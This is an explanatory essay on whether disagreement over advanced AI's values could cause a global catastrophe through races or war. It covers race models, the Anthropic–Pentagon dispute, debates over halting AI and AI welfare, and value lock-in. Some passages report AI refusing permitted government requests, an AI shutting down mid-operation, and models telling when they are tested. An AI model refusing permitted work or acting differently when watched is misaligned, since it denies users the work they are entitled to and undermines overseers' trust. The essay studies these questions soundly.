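# Conflict over the values of advanced AI as a global catastrophic risk

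## What is the worry about fighting over AI's values?

Some researchers worry that disagreement over what a very powerful AI should value, and whose wishes it should follow, could lead to a conflict large enough to harm people everywhere. For example, two states might each be about a year from finishing an AI that could run the world's economy and command its armies. One government believes that society must follow God's law and plans to have its AI uphold that law everywhere. The other plans to have its AI protect adults' freedom to live as they choose everywhere, including from the first government's clergy. Each finds the other's moral order abhorrent and expects that whichever state finishes first will impose its values permanently.

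Either government could drop safety tests to save time, or sabotage or bomb the other's data centers. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a state project to build superintelligence would probably provoke rivals to threaten or use force against it. The two governments could also agree to share control or stop development. But even if both are sincere and ordinarily cautious, each may judge a war less bad than centuries under the other's rules.

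### The argument in five steps

Written out in general form, the worry has five steps. After each step stands the question, or questions, that test it.

1. Groups disagree about AI values. *Who disagrees about AI's values today, and how far have the disputes gone?*
2. Advanced AI raises the stakes of that disagreement. *Why would more powerful AI make the same disagreement matter more?*
3. High stakes make some groups race or fight. *When would groups fight over AI instead of making a deal? Do opposed moral values make real conflicts more likely or harder to settle? Does disagreement about values make a race to build AI more dangerous?*
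4. Some of these conflicts could be global in scale. *How could a conflict over AI become a global catastrophe?*
5. So disagreement about AI values adds to global catastrophic risk. *How strong is the case, taken as a whole?*

Two further questions are about remedies: *Would an AI that follows everyone's values remove the reason to fight?* and *Could deals, shared control or a halt lower the stakes?* A successful remedy would break the chain at step 2 or step 3.

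The word "adds" in step 5 means the argument succeeds only if a world with the disagreement is more dangerous than the same world without it. Two states might fight over AI simply because each fears the other's army, and a war that would have happened anyway doesn't add to the total risk. Step 3 looks like the most open to challenge of the five, since most moral disagreements, even bitter ones, never lead to violence. States with opposed religions, for example, routinely trade with each other.

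"Groups" can mean states, companies, parties or religious movements. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) points out that research on advanced AI and war has focused almost entirely on great powers. It argues that civil wars, proxy wars and conflicts with non-state groups could also contribute to catastrophe, partly by drawing the great powers in. All the routes it describes depend on smaller actors acquiring capable AI, and it does not try to forecast when that might happen.

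The idea dates from about 2004, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an AI that would act on what humanity would want if it knew more. One of the proposal's aims was to "avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight" over the AI's starting point. In 2005 the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted in *The Artilect War* that a war over whether to build godlike machines at all would kill billions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled teams racing to build the first AI and found that the danger grows with "enmity", their measure of how bad a rival's success is for a team. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warned that because of an advanced AI's power, states could take extreme measures, even mass killing, to decide whose values it follows.

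### What the terms mean

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does severe harm to humanity worldwide, up to and including extinction. Researchers broadly agree on this idea but not on a numerical threshold. Baum and Barrett (2018) refer to significant harm to global human civilization. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study from the research institute RAND, use similar words and also include incidents that set civilization back. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reports two numerical thresholds. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set theirs at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation uses a tenth of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people.

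Whether a war counts as a global catastrophe can depend on the threshold chosen. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, so a repeat would meet the lower threshold but fall far short of the higher one. In one model that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, a nuclear war between the United States and Russia kills over five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocks the sun, which would meet both thresholds. A rival group of modelers expects less soot and milder effects.

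Existential risk is a narrower idea than global catastrophic risk. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, follow Bostrom in reserving the term for harms that reach nearly all future generations and either kill people or ruin their lives permanently. A conflict over AI could be a global catastrophe without being existential. Only the harm of the conflict itself counts here, because whether the winner's rule would be a second catastrophe depends on whose values one judges by, which is what the conflict is about.

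Advanced AI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. It includes superintelligence, which far exceeds them. Much of the literature uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for roughly the lower end of this range, but definitions vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AGI to match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. The earlier *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) requires it to be much better than humans at every kind of intellectual work.

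AI values are the goals and priorities that guide what an AI system does, whether its makers chose them or it learned them in training. An AI can have values in this sense without having feelings or consciousness. For example, an AI that allocates a hospital's budget has values if it consistently favors many small treatments over a few life-saving ones.

The stakes for a group are the difference in value, as the group sees it, between a future under its own values and a future under its rival's. Suppose a group scores possible futures from 0, a disaster, to 1, the future it would choose for itself. If it gives its rival's future 0.9, the stakes are 0.1 and hardly worth fighting over. If it gives that future 0.1, the stakes are 0.9. The stakes can differ between the two sides. In the invented case, the second government may think life under religious law would be unbearable, while the first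 expects that believers could keep praying under the second's rules. Each government acts on its own estimate of the stakes, which may be badly wrong.

### Whether an AI obeys, and whom it obeys

Alignment means making an AI system act on the values its makers intend. Whose values those should be is a separate question. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish the technical problem of how to align an AI with given goals from the ethical problem of which goals to give it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duty to regulate AI, also separates the question "Whose values should count?" from the problem of keeping control.

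In the invented case, engineers in both capitals are working on the first problem, whether the AI will obey, while their governments disagree about the second, whom it will obey. Even if someone published a perfect solution to the first problem that anyone could use, the governments would still disagree about the second.

Aligning AI might even make this worry worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that people cannot use an AI to carry out a plan for domination unless it is aligned well enough to follow them reliably. They are concerned with misuse by people whose goals are thoughtless or malicious, but the same reasoning applies to groups that mean well. An aligned AI reliably does what its owner asks, which is a problem for any group that abhors the request.

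The more likely alignment is to work, the more a group gains by winning the race instead of losing it. Suppose alignment works with probability *p*, whichever side wins. If it works, the group gets 1 when it wins and 1 − *S* when its rival wins, where *S* is the group's stakes. If it fails, the AI slips out of control and everyone gets 0. The group can therefore expect *p* from winning and *p* × (1 − *S*) from losing, a difference of *p* × *S*. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues contains the same product, safety times enmity. With stakes of 0.9, winning instead of losing is worth 0.18 if alignment has a one-in-five chance of working, and 0.9, five times as much, if alignment is certain to work.

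While alignment is unreliable, the two governments also share a reason to slow down, because disaster follows in four cases out of five no matter who wins. Solving alignment removes that shared reason and leaves their disagreement over who should win.

This does not make solving alignment bad. In the same example, the loser's prospects also rise, from 0.02 to 0.1, so both sides gain as long as the fiercer competition does not lead to war. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say the tradeoff between the two dangers depends on circumstances, and they think some ways of aligning AI need not make misuse easier. Obedient AI might also help rivals settle. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions systems that search for compromises people have missed, monitor agreements or mediate. But it also predicts that AI agents that serve their users well will reproduce those users' existing mix of cooperation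 and competition, and it notes that rivals will also adopt AI to get ahead of each other.

### Three neighboring worries

The best-known fear about advanced AI is that its makers fail at alignment and it turns on people, pursuing goals nobody chose at the expense of humanity as a whole. Conflict over AI's values could be dangerous even without such a failure. In the invented case, both AIs could do exactly what their governments want. Such conflict can also make loss of control more likely, for example if a government drops safety tests to beat a hated rival.

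A second fear is that AI will be used as an ordinary weapon, such as a drone swarm or a tool for cyberattack, in a war that may be about a border or an oil field. The worry here is instead that parties will fight over AI itself, which they might do with weapons from the last century. The two may be hard to separate in practice. Rendall and colleagues note that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a war there could be about both territory and AI.

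Everyday quarrels over chatbot bias, such as whether a model leans left or right or insults a religion, are also disagreements about AI values and belong to step 1. But their stakes are low, because a user who dislikes one chatbot can open another, and nobody expects a product's tone to permanently settle the world's moral values.

A war over values doesn't fit obviously into common lists of AI risks. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on labor markets. Vold and Harris's division into accidents, misuse and "structural" risks fits better. Structural risks arise when a technology changes the political and military setting in which people act. For example, a cautious government might attack a neighbor it would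 otherwise never have attacked, because the neighbor is about to finish an AI.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI agents now do a crucial part of the engineering for new AI systems. Rendall and colleagues see this as a possible early stage of AI improving itself. They also cite a 2026 paper that found AI systems are more persuasive than expert humans, and evidence that leading models can often tell when they are being tested. The 2,778 experts surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since moved much earlier. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived.

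Political leaders already talk as if the stakes were enormous. President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (Elgan 2026, *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*). Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, were due to continue their talks on AI at a summit in Shenzhen in November (Liu and Widder 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). Liu and Widder doubt that the race is as real as the talk about it, and Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is bent on racing to superintelligence. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects to a similar warning from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and asks how a slim lead in AI models would turn into military domination.

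It is also unclear how much of this alarm is about values. Senator Chris Coons, whom Elgan also quotes, fears Chinese weapons, cyberattacks and damage to the American economy, and a government could fear all of those from a rival that shared its morals. Yet a British or Canadian lead in AI would hardly alarm Washington as much, presumably partly because Americans expect those countries to use AI differently than China would.

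## Who disagrees about AI's values today, and how far have the disputes gone?

Disputes over AI values have led to national rules, rival companies, a US government ban on a leading AI developer and an alleged firebombing. No government is known to have used force against another over such a dispute. The four disagreements that matter most here are about which political order AI should serve, who may limit what a model does, whether anyone should build machines that could replace people, and whether AI systems deserve moral concern.

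### Which political order should AI serve?

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English from the law firm Sidley, require AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values" and forbid them to incite people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. A chatbot that urged its users to end one-party rule would therefore break the law.

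The Chinese government presents its rules on generative AI as ordinary public protection. Article 1 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, as translated by Digital Policy Alert, lists their aims as the healthy development of AI, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens. Zou and Zhang, scholars in Sydney and Beijing, describe the rules as concerned above all with information safety and security. On this view, a chatbot is a kind of publisher, and Chinese publishers already work under similar limits.

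In July 2025, US President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The White House budget office (OMB) explained how to apply it in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Language models that federal agencies buy must be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The administration argues that a government needs reliable answers, free of anyone's social agenda.

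Critics doubt that the order is neutral. It names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of ideological bias, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), so people who hold those ideals will think it takes a side. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organizations asked the government to drop the requirements from its contracts because the requirements are ill-defined.

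The two sets of rules conflict, but no model has to follow both. If one did, it could hardly give an accurate history of the Chinese army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, as Washington asks, and also satisfy the Chinese authorities. China's rules cover services offered to the public inside China, and the final version dropped the fines of up to 100,000 yuan in an earlier draft, as The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* reports. The American rules cover only what federal agencies buy, and a company that breaks them risks losing a contract.

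This disagreement has gone as far as domestic regulation. Neither government's rules require the other country's AI to change, and people in each country can use models that comply with its laws.

### Who sets the limits, the maker or the state?

A much sharper conflict broke out between the US government and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had supplied defense and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for military customers always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. In fall 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. The details come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern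 District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, gave the department two practical reasons for keeping the limits: Claude was not yet reliable enough for decisions about killing, and AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The company also objected on moral grounds, saying that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

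For the department, the issue was who commands the military. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would need to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. The America First Policy Institute supported the department, arguing that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It added that a supplier who can withhold a crucial technology is a danger even if it means no harm.

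The Pentagon and Anthropic may not have disagreed much about what Claude should do. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If the two sides did largely agree, they were fighting mainly over who had the right to forbid these uses. People who agree on how an AI should behave can still fight over who controls it, particularly when neither side trusts the other to keep its word.

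#### From contract talks to a government ban

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to address sabotage, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

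Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even outside defense. The talks continued, and on March 4, a day after Hegseth formalized the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time of the break.

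Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing them and had no good evidence that the company would sabotage anything. She noted that Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract.

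A month later, a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas gave weight to the limits that Anthropic trains into Claude itself, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. He also described how the company trains Claude to respect values such as privacy and political freedom. He wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

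The judges interpreted some of the same events differently. An Anthropic executive had asked about the use of Claude in a military operation, and in Katsas's view this left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin pointed out that Amodei had told the department, before it acted, that the company had no objection to that use. She also noted that when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

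The case is still open. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the law did not authorize the government's action (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court for a new hearing in October, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse expects the court to grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

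#### How much was about values?

In this dispute, the government went as far as imposing a legal sanction on Anthropic and threatening to compel it to provide its model. Moral disagreement was clearly part of the dispute, since Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's ideology as well as its contract terms, and Anthropic accepted large losses over a principle. But the Washington court's majority held that the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety.

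The timing partly supports the majority. Anthropic had promoted limits on military AI for years when the department awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Officials had also given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while the disputed limits were in force. The conflict began when the department demanded unrestricted use and set a deadline. Lin could reply that a customer who merely dislikes a contract buys elsewhere, and that ordering other companies to shun the supplier looks like punishment. Hegseth had said the department had many other vendors.

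### Should anyone build machines that could replace people?

In 2005, Hugo de Garis predicted a war over whether to build "artilects", his term for godlike artificial intellects, and named its two sides. "Cosmists" want to build artilects and accept that these may spread across the universe and leave humanity behind to die out. "Terrans" want to prevent this for the sake of people on Earth. A third group, the "Cyborgs", hope to turn themselves into artilects by altering their own brains. De Garis gave arguments for both main sides and concluded that he was a Cosmist.

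He forecast billions of deaths by extrapolating the rise in war deaths over the previous two centuries. This is weak evidence, because no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, and we can't infer from a trend in deaths whether people would fight over artilects. But his two camps do have modern counterparts.

The movement to halt advanced AI development is the closest thing today to the Terrans. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that more than 30,000 people signed an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. In October 2025 the organization behind that letter, the Future of Life Institute, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific agreement that it can be done safely.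 On the other side, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk that AI will succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it.

#### Most of the argument is about forecasts

Few of those who oppose a halt share Sutton's view. Many think that AI won't threaten humanity, or that people can manage the danger as it appears. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to measure how much of the dispute is about values. They used several language models to break down arguments by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and value judgments. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find where they first diverged.

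On existential risk, the two sides contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs compared. Most of the contradictions came from differing forecasts and beliefs about causes. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

This is a good sign for peace, because people who want the same thing have less reason to fight over the result. But podcast guests don't represent the public, let alone governments. Disagreements about forecasts can also be hard to settle in time if the decisive evidence would be the catastrophe itself.

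Researchers who stress AI's present harms, such as discrimination, also disagree with those who stress future extinction, partly over values. Bristow and colleagues trace the dispute partly to disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is. They add that the first group tends to prioritize the people most burdened now, while the second tends to prioritize the greatest number of people, including future generations. Yet both groups want stronger regulation, and many researchers fit neither camp. Bristow and colleagues warn against sorting people into opposed groups, which scholars of conflict regard as a risk factor for destructive escalation.

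#### The quarrel behind OpenAI

An argument about machines replacing people helped to create OpenAI. In his 2024 lawsuit against the company, Elon Musk said he had warned Larry Page, a founder of Google, that AI might make humanity irrelevant or extinct. According to Musk, Page replied that this would just be the next stage of evolution and accused him of favoring his own species. Musk repeated the story when he testified at the trial in 2026. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two argue at a party, gives a similar account in *Life 3.0* (2017). Neither account comes from Page, and Tegmark shared many of Musk's worries.

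The disagreement mattered because Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who went on to run OpenAI, emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and suggested that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They and several others announced OpenAI that December. If Musk had trusted Page's values, he would have had less reason to fund a competitor.

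OpenAI's founders had other motives too. Altman's email, which became public through the lawsuit, didn't mention Page's philosophy, and a chance to rival Google in a promising technology would have attracted ambitious people anyway. By 2017 the founders were fighting over control of the laboratory. Musk wanted to lead a new for-profit company, but his colleagues Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected that this could give him absolute power over advanced AI. They reminded him that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an AI dictatorship. Musk later proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. He left the board in 2018 and started a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023.

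Anthropic has a similar origin. Its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, partly because they wanted a greater focus on safety. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers complained that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and that it had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

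So moral distrust has at least twice given people a reason to found a rival laboratory, which then increased the competition. How much difference this made is uncertain, because AI became so profitable that other companies would surely have entered the field anyway, and several Chinese laboratories did so without any such quarrel. The race models discussed later bear on whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous.

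#### Threats and violence

A few individuals have gone further. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after learning of a threat. *Wired* reported that the company linked the threat to a man formerly associated with Stop AI, a protest group.

In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas. They said he went to OpenAI's headquarters afterwards and threatened to burn it down, and that he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI and advocated killing the heads of AI companies. If the allegations in the criminal complaint are true, the attacker was motivated by a belief that AI is dangerous, and he wanted humanity to survive, as most of his targets also do.

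Some violence connected to AI has little to do with AI's values. In the same month, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note opposing data centers. The note didn't show what the shooter thought AI should value, and local opponents of such projects usually worry about electricity bills, water and noise.

Only isolated people have committed apparent political violence over whether to build advanced AI. Nothing like de Garis's two armed camps exists. The large organizations seeking a halt are campaigning for laws and treaties, and they condemn attacks.

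### Do AI systems themselves matter morally?

People also disagree about whether AI systems could have interests of their own that deserve respect. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that some AI systems might realistically be conscious, or have morally important goals, in the near future. They think companies should start assessing their models and preparing policies now, because ignoring a being that can suffer could do great harm.

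Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, took the opposite position in a 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He sees no evidence that today's systems are conscious and wants companies to avoid building ones that seem to be. He fears that many users will otherwise believe such systems are conscious and campaign for AI rights, which would distract from the needs of people and animals and create a new source of division.

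Americans already disagreed about AI sentience and rights in 2023. In a national survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to nonhuman minds, about one in five adults said that some existing AI systems were sentient, meaning able to feel. 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69 percent supported a ban on creating it. The last two views are compatible, since someone could oppose making such a being and still want to protect it once it exists. The survey is three years old, and people have since spent far more time talking to much more capable systems.

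The philosopher Jonathan Birch has forecast serious "social ruptures" between people who believe that AI systems have feelings and people who consider this a delusion. He told *The Guardian* in 2024 that the split might also divide countries, as attitudes to animal welfare do. The dispute could turn bitter, because believers would think sceptics were enslaving or killing feeling beings, while sceptics would think people were losing jobs, money or safety for the sake of machines.

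Koçak and colleagues found that values and definitions played a larger part in the debate over AI and human relationships than in the one over extinction. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded an AI companion company, argued that such companions make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the measurements, but he questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner was what people should be seeking. More evidence might likewise fail to settle a dispute over whether a machine truly suffers, because both sides could agree about everything that instruments can measure.

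So far this disagreement has led to argument, company policies and a little legislation. In 2025, Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. There is no large movement for AI rights yet, and no documented case of violence in support of them.

### From companies and lone attackers to states

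None of these disputes has led to military conflict between countries. China and the United States disagree most deeply about political order, yet their rules on AI's political content apply to their own companies and suppliers. The harshest official action targeted a company in the government's own country, and people acting alone carried out the attacks.

The Anthropic case still gives some idea of how a state might behave. The US government treated a company's limit on its AI as a threat to government authority. Within days of its ultimatum, it moved from negotiation to a government-wide ban, even though it could buy similar models from other companies. A government might react more strongly to a foreign rival whose AI it could neither buy nor control.

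But there are reasons to expect restraint. Michael kept negotiating with Amodei after the ban, and by April officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. Each side wanted something from the other, as is true of most pairs of states. Anthropic could also go to court, and judges overturned part of what the government had done. Two states in a similar dispute would have no court that could force either to back down, so their dispute may not end as peacefully.

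The absence of war is also weak evidence, because nobody has yet had an AI that could impose one group's values on everyone else. A government that dislikes a foreign chatbot can block it, which is far easier than going to war. The disputes so far show that the disagreement is real and that some people will make large sacrifices over it, but we can't infer from them what states would do if they believed that losing was permanent.

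## Why would more powerful AI make the same disagreement matter more?

A moral disagreement does little damage while neither side can force its view on the other. A vegetarian and a butcher can live on the same street for decades, even if the vegetarian thinks the butcher takes part in mass killing. If vegetarians could permanently close every slaughterhouse, the butcher would have a strong reason to care what they believe. Advanced AI could give one group that kind of power over everyone else, so the same disagreement could do far more damage even if the group's values became no more extreme.

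### The argument from variance in human values

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out this reasoning in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024). AI Impacts is a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People who broadly agree about what is good in today's world might, with much more power, want futures that they would consider catastrophic in each other's hands.
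2. AI may give some people or groups the power to get something closer to the future they want.
3. So the result may be catastrophic by the values of most other people.

One example compares a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, with a Christian. Today both might work to reduce poverty. If they had far more control, the utilitarian might replace humanity with systems that produce pleasure efficiently but are unaware of the real world, while the Christian might devote most of the world's resources to glorifying God. Each would see the other's future as a radical loss.

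On the scale from 0 to 1, the utilitarian and the Christian might each rate the other's plans 0.95 today, because they would run a good charity in much the same way. If they had unlimited power, the utilitarian might rate the Christian's future 0.1. Its worshippers could be happy, but the same resources could have produced far more pleasure. The Christian might rate the utilitarian's future 0, because there would be no people left in it. Their values haven't changed, but the stakes have risen from 0.05 to 0.9 for the utilitarian and to 1 for the Christian.

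The example is a caricature, since few utilitarians or Christians want either future. But the argument holds as long as some of the people who might gain such power want something that others abhor. In this argument, Grace and colleagues describe how one group's success could be a catastrophe by everyone else's standards, without mentioning fighting. Conflict becomes a danger because rival groups can foresee this outcome and try to stop each other.

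### Why moral views separate at the extremes

People who agree about thousands of ordinary cases may still disagree about unusual ones. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, a 2018 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains why. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Similarly, three measures of happiness all rank a millionaire with a loving family above a prisoner in chronic pain, but each puts different countries first: Scandinavian countries when surveys ask people to rate their lives, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is.

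Alexander thinks people learn morality from clear cases like that one. Giving to charity is good, stealing from the poor is bad, and nobody takes a moral system seriously if it gets these wrong. But these cases don't settle what to do with the power to remake the world. He compares moral systems to the train lines around San Francisco, several of which share track before splitting and ending on opposite sides of the map. Passengers need to know which line they are on only if they are traveling past the split.

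Statistics alone would imply much lower stakes. Suppose two moral views score all possible futures, the scores follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Out of an enormous number of futures, the one that scores highest on the first view will on average score 90 percent as high on the second view as that view's own top choice, measured from the score of an average future. The stakes would then be only about 0.1. But Alexander says that for a religious believer, a universe of nervous tissue in permanent euphoria is an abomination rather than the second-best outcome. For the stakes to be that high, the correlation has to break down outside familiar cases.

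In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how two views may match over a narrow range of realistic options because people developed both to fit the same intuitions. Someone with vast power can choose from a far wider range, where those intuitions no longer keep the views in agreement, so the best option on one view may be worthless on the other. Yudkowsky uses this reasoning to argue that an AI with slightly wrong values would ruin the future, and Carlsmith asks why it wouldn't also apply between humans. In one of Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future, people live in machines that simulate ideal experiences, and some of Carlsmith's friends would approve of that. Classical utilitarians count both happiness and suffering, while negative utilitarians only want to reduce suffering. The two groups have similar educations and read the same blogs, but at the extreme,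 classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians want an empty one.

Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, and he expects that many people would use absolute power far better than a misaligned AI would. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives a reason to doubt the argument, which is that Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of human values, such as the dislike of boredom, rather than varying those values slightly. Leaving the nose off a face would "prove" in the same way that human faces are fragile. Faces can vary slightly and still be faces, and a future shaped by slightly different values may likewise be one that most people would like.

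A person may also stop short of where their doctrine leads. Alexander finds the extreme conclusions of every doctrine repugnant, including those he is drawn to, and a ruler who felt the same would not act on them. The variance argument is therefore most worrying when a ruler would follow a principle to any conclusion, or tell an AI to do so.

### What power, permanence and size add

Carlsmith points out that societies deliberately use checks and balances to keep people from becoming dictators, so most people never find out what their neighbors would do with that much power. He suggests that the problem is partly one of power instead of values. A decisive advantage, a lead in power large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others, would remove those checks.

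Groups that need each other probably agree more about morality than they would if one of them no longer needed the rest. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill note in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that people have practical reasons to conform to the society around them. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Nobody could put that kind of pressure on a group with a decisive advantage.

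#### How AI could make a regime last

Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, and it lasted twelve years. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI could remove each of the usual reasons why regimes fall or change course.

Leaders die, and their successors often think differently. A written constitution records only a little of what its drafters believed, but an AI could store a movement's values in great detail and apply them to questions that nobody had foreseen. If many computers store copies of these values and correct errors by majority vote, the chance that random damage will corrupt the values falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. An AI's values might still drift as it learns, but a regime could detect this by regularly starting a fresh copy of the original system and checking whether it approves of current decisions.

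Coups usually succeed because soldiers or police change sides, which loyal AI soldiers wouldn't do. A regime that already dominated the world would have no foreign army to fear. It could also watch everyone closely enough to stop a rival from arming.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. They are confident that it could preserve its data and defend itself, but less confident that an AI's values would stay stable. They also assume that someone solves alignment. They discuss what is feasible rather than what is likely, and perhaps hardly anyone would want to build an institution that they could never change. But a government could start out wanting only a few decades of stability and then extend them step by step.

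Lock-in means that one set of values or rulers can no longer be displaced. It raises the stakes because it removes the second chance that losers usually get. If a regime has a 2 percent chance of falling each year, it lasts 50 years on average, and its younger opponents can hope to outlive it. If AI reduces that chance to one in 100,000, the average is 100,000 years. People who would have waited for a bad government to end might decide they have to prevent this one from starting.

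#### How much there is to win

The prize may also be much larger than anything people have fought over before. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that the people who make the big decisions after advanced AI arrives will be millions or even billions of times richer than people today, and that they may decide how to use other galaxies. If every happy life counts equally, wherever and whenever someone lives it, then control of that future matters far more than anything that could happen on Earth this century, including a world war. Someone who mainly wants a good life for their grandchildren has no reason to think this way, because a billion galaxies would hardly do more for the grandchildren than one pleasant planet.

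### Values that a modest share can satisfy

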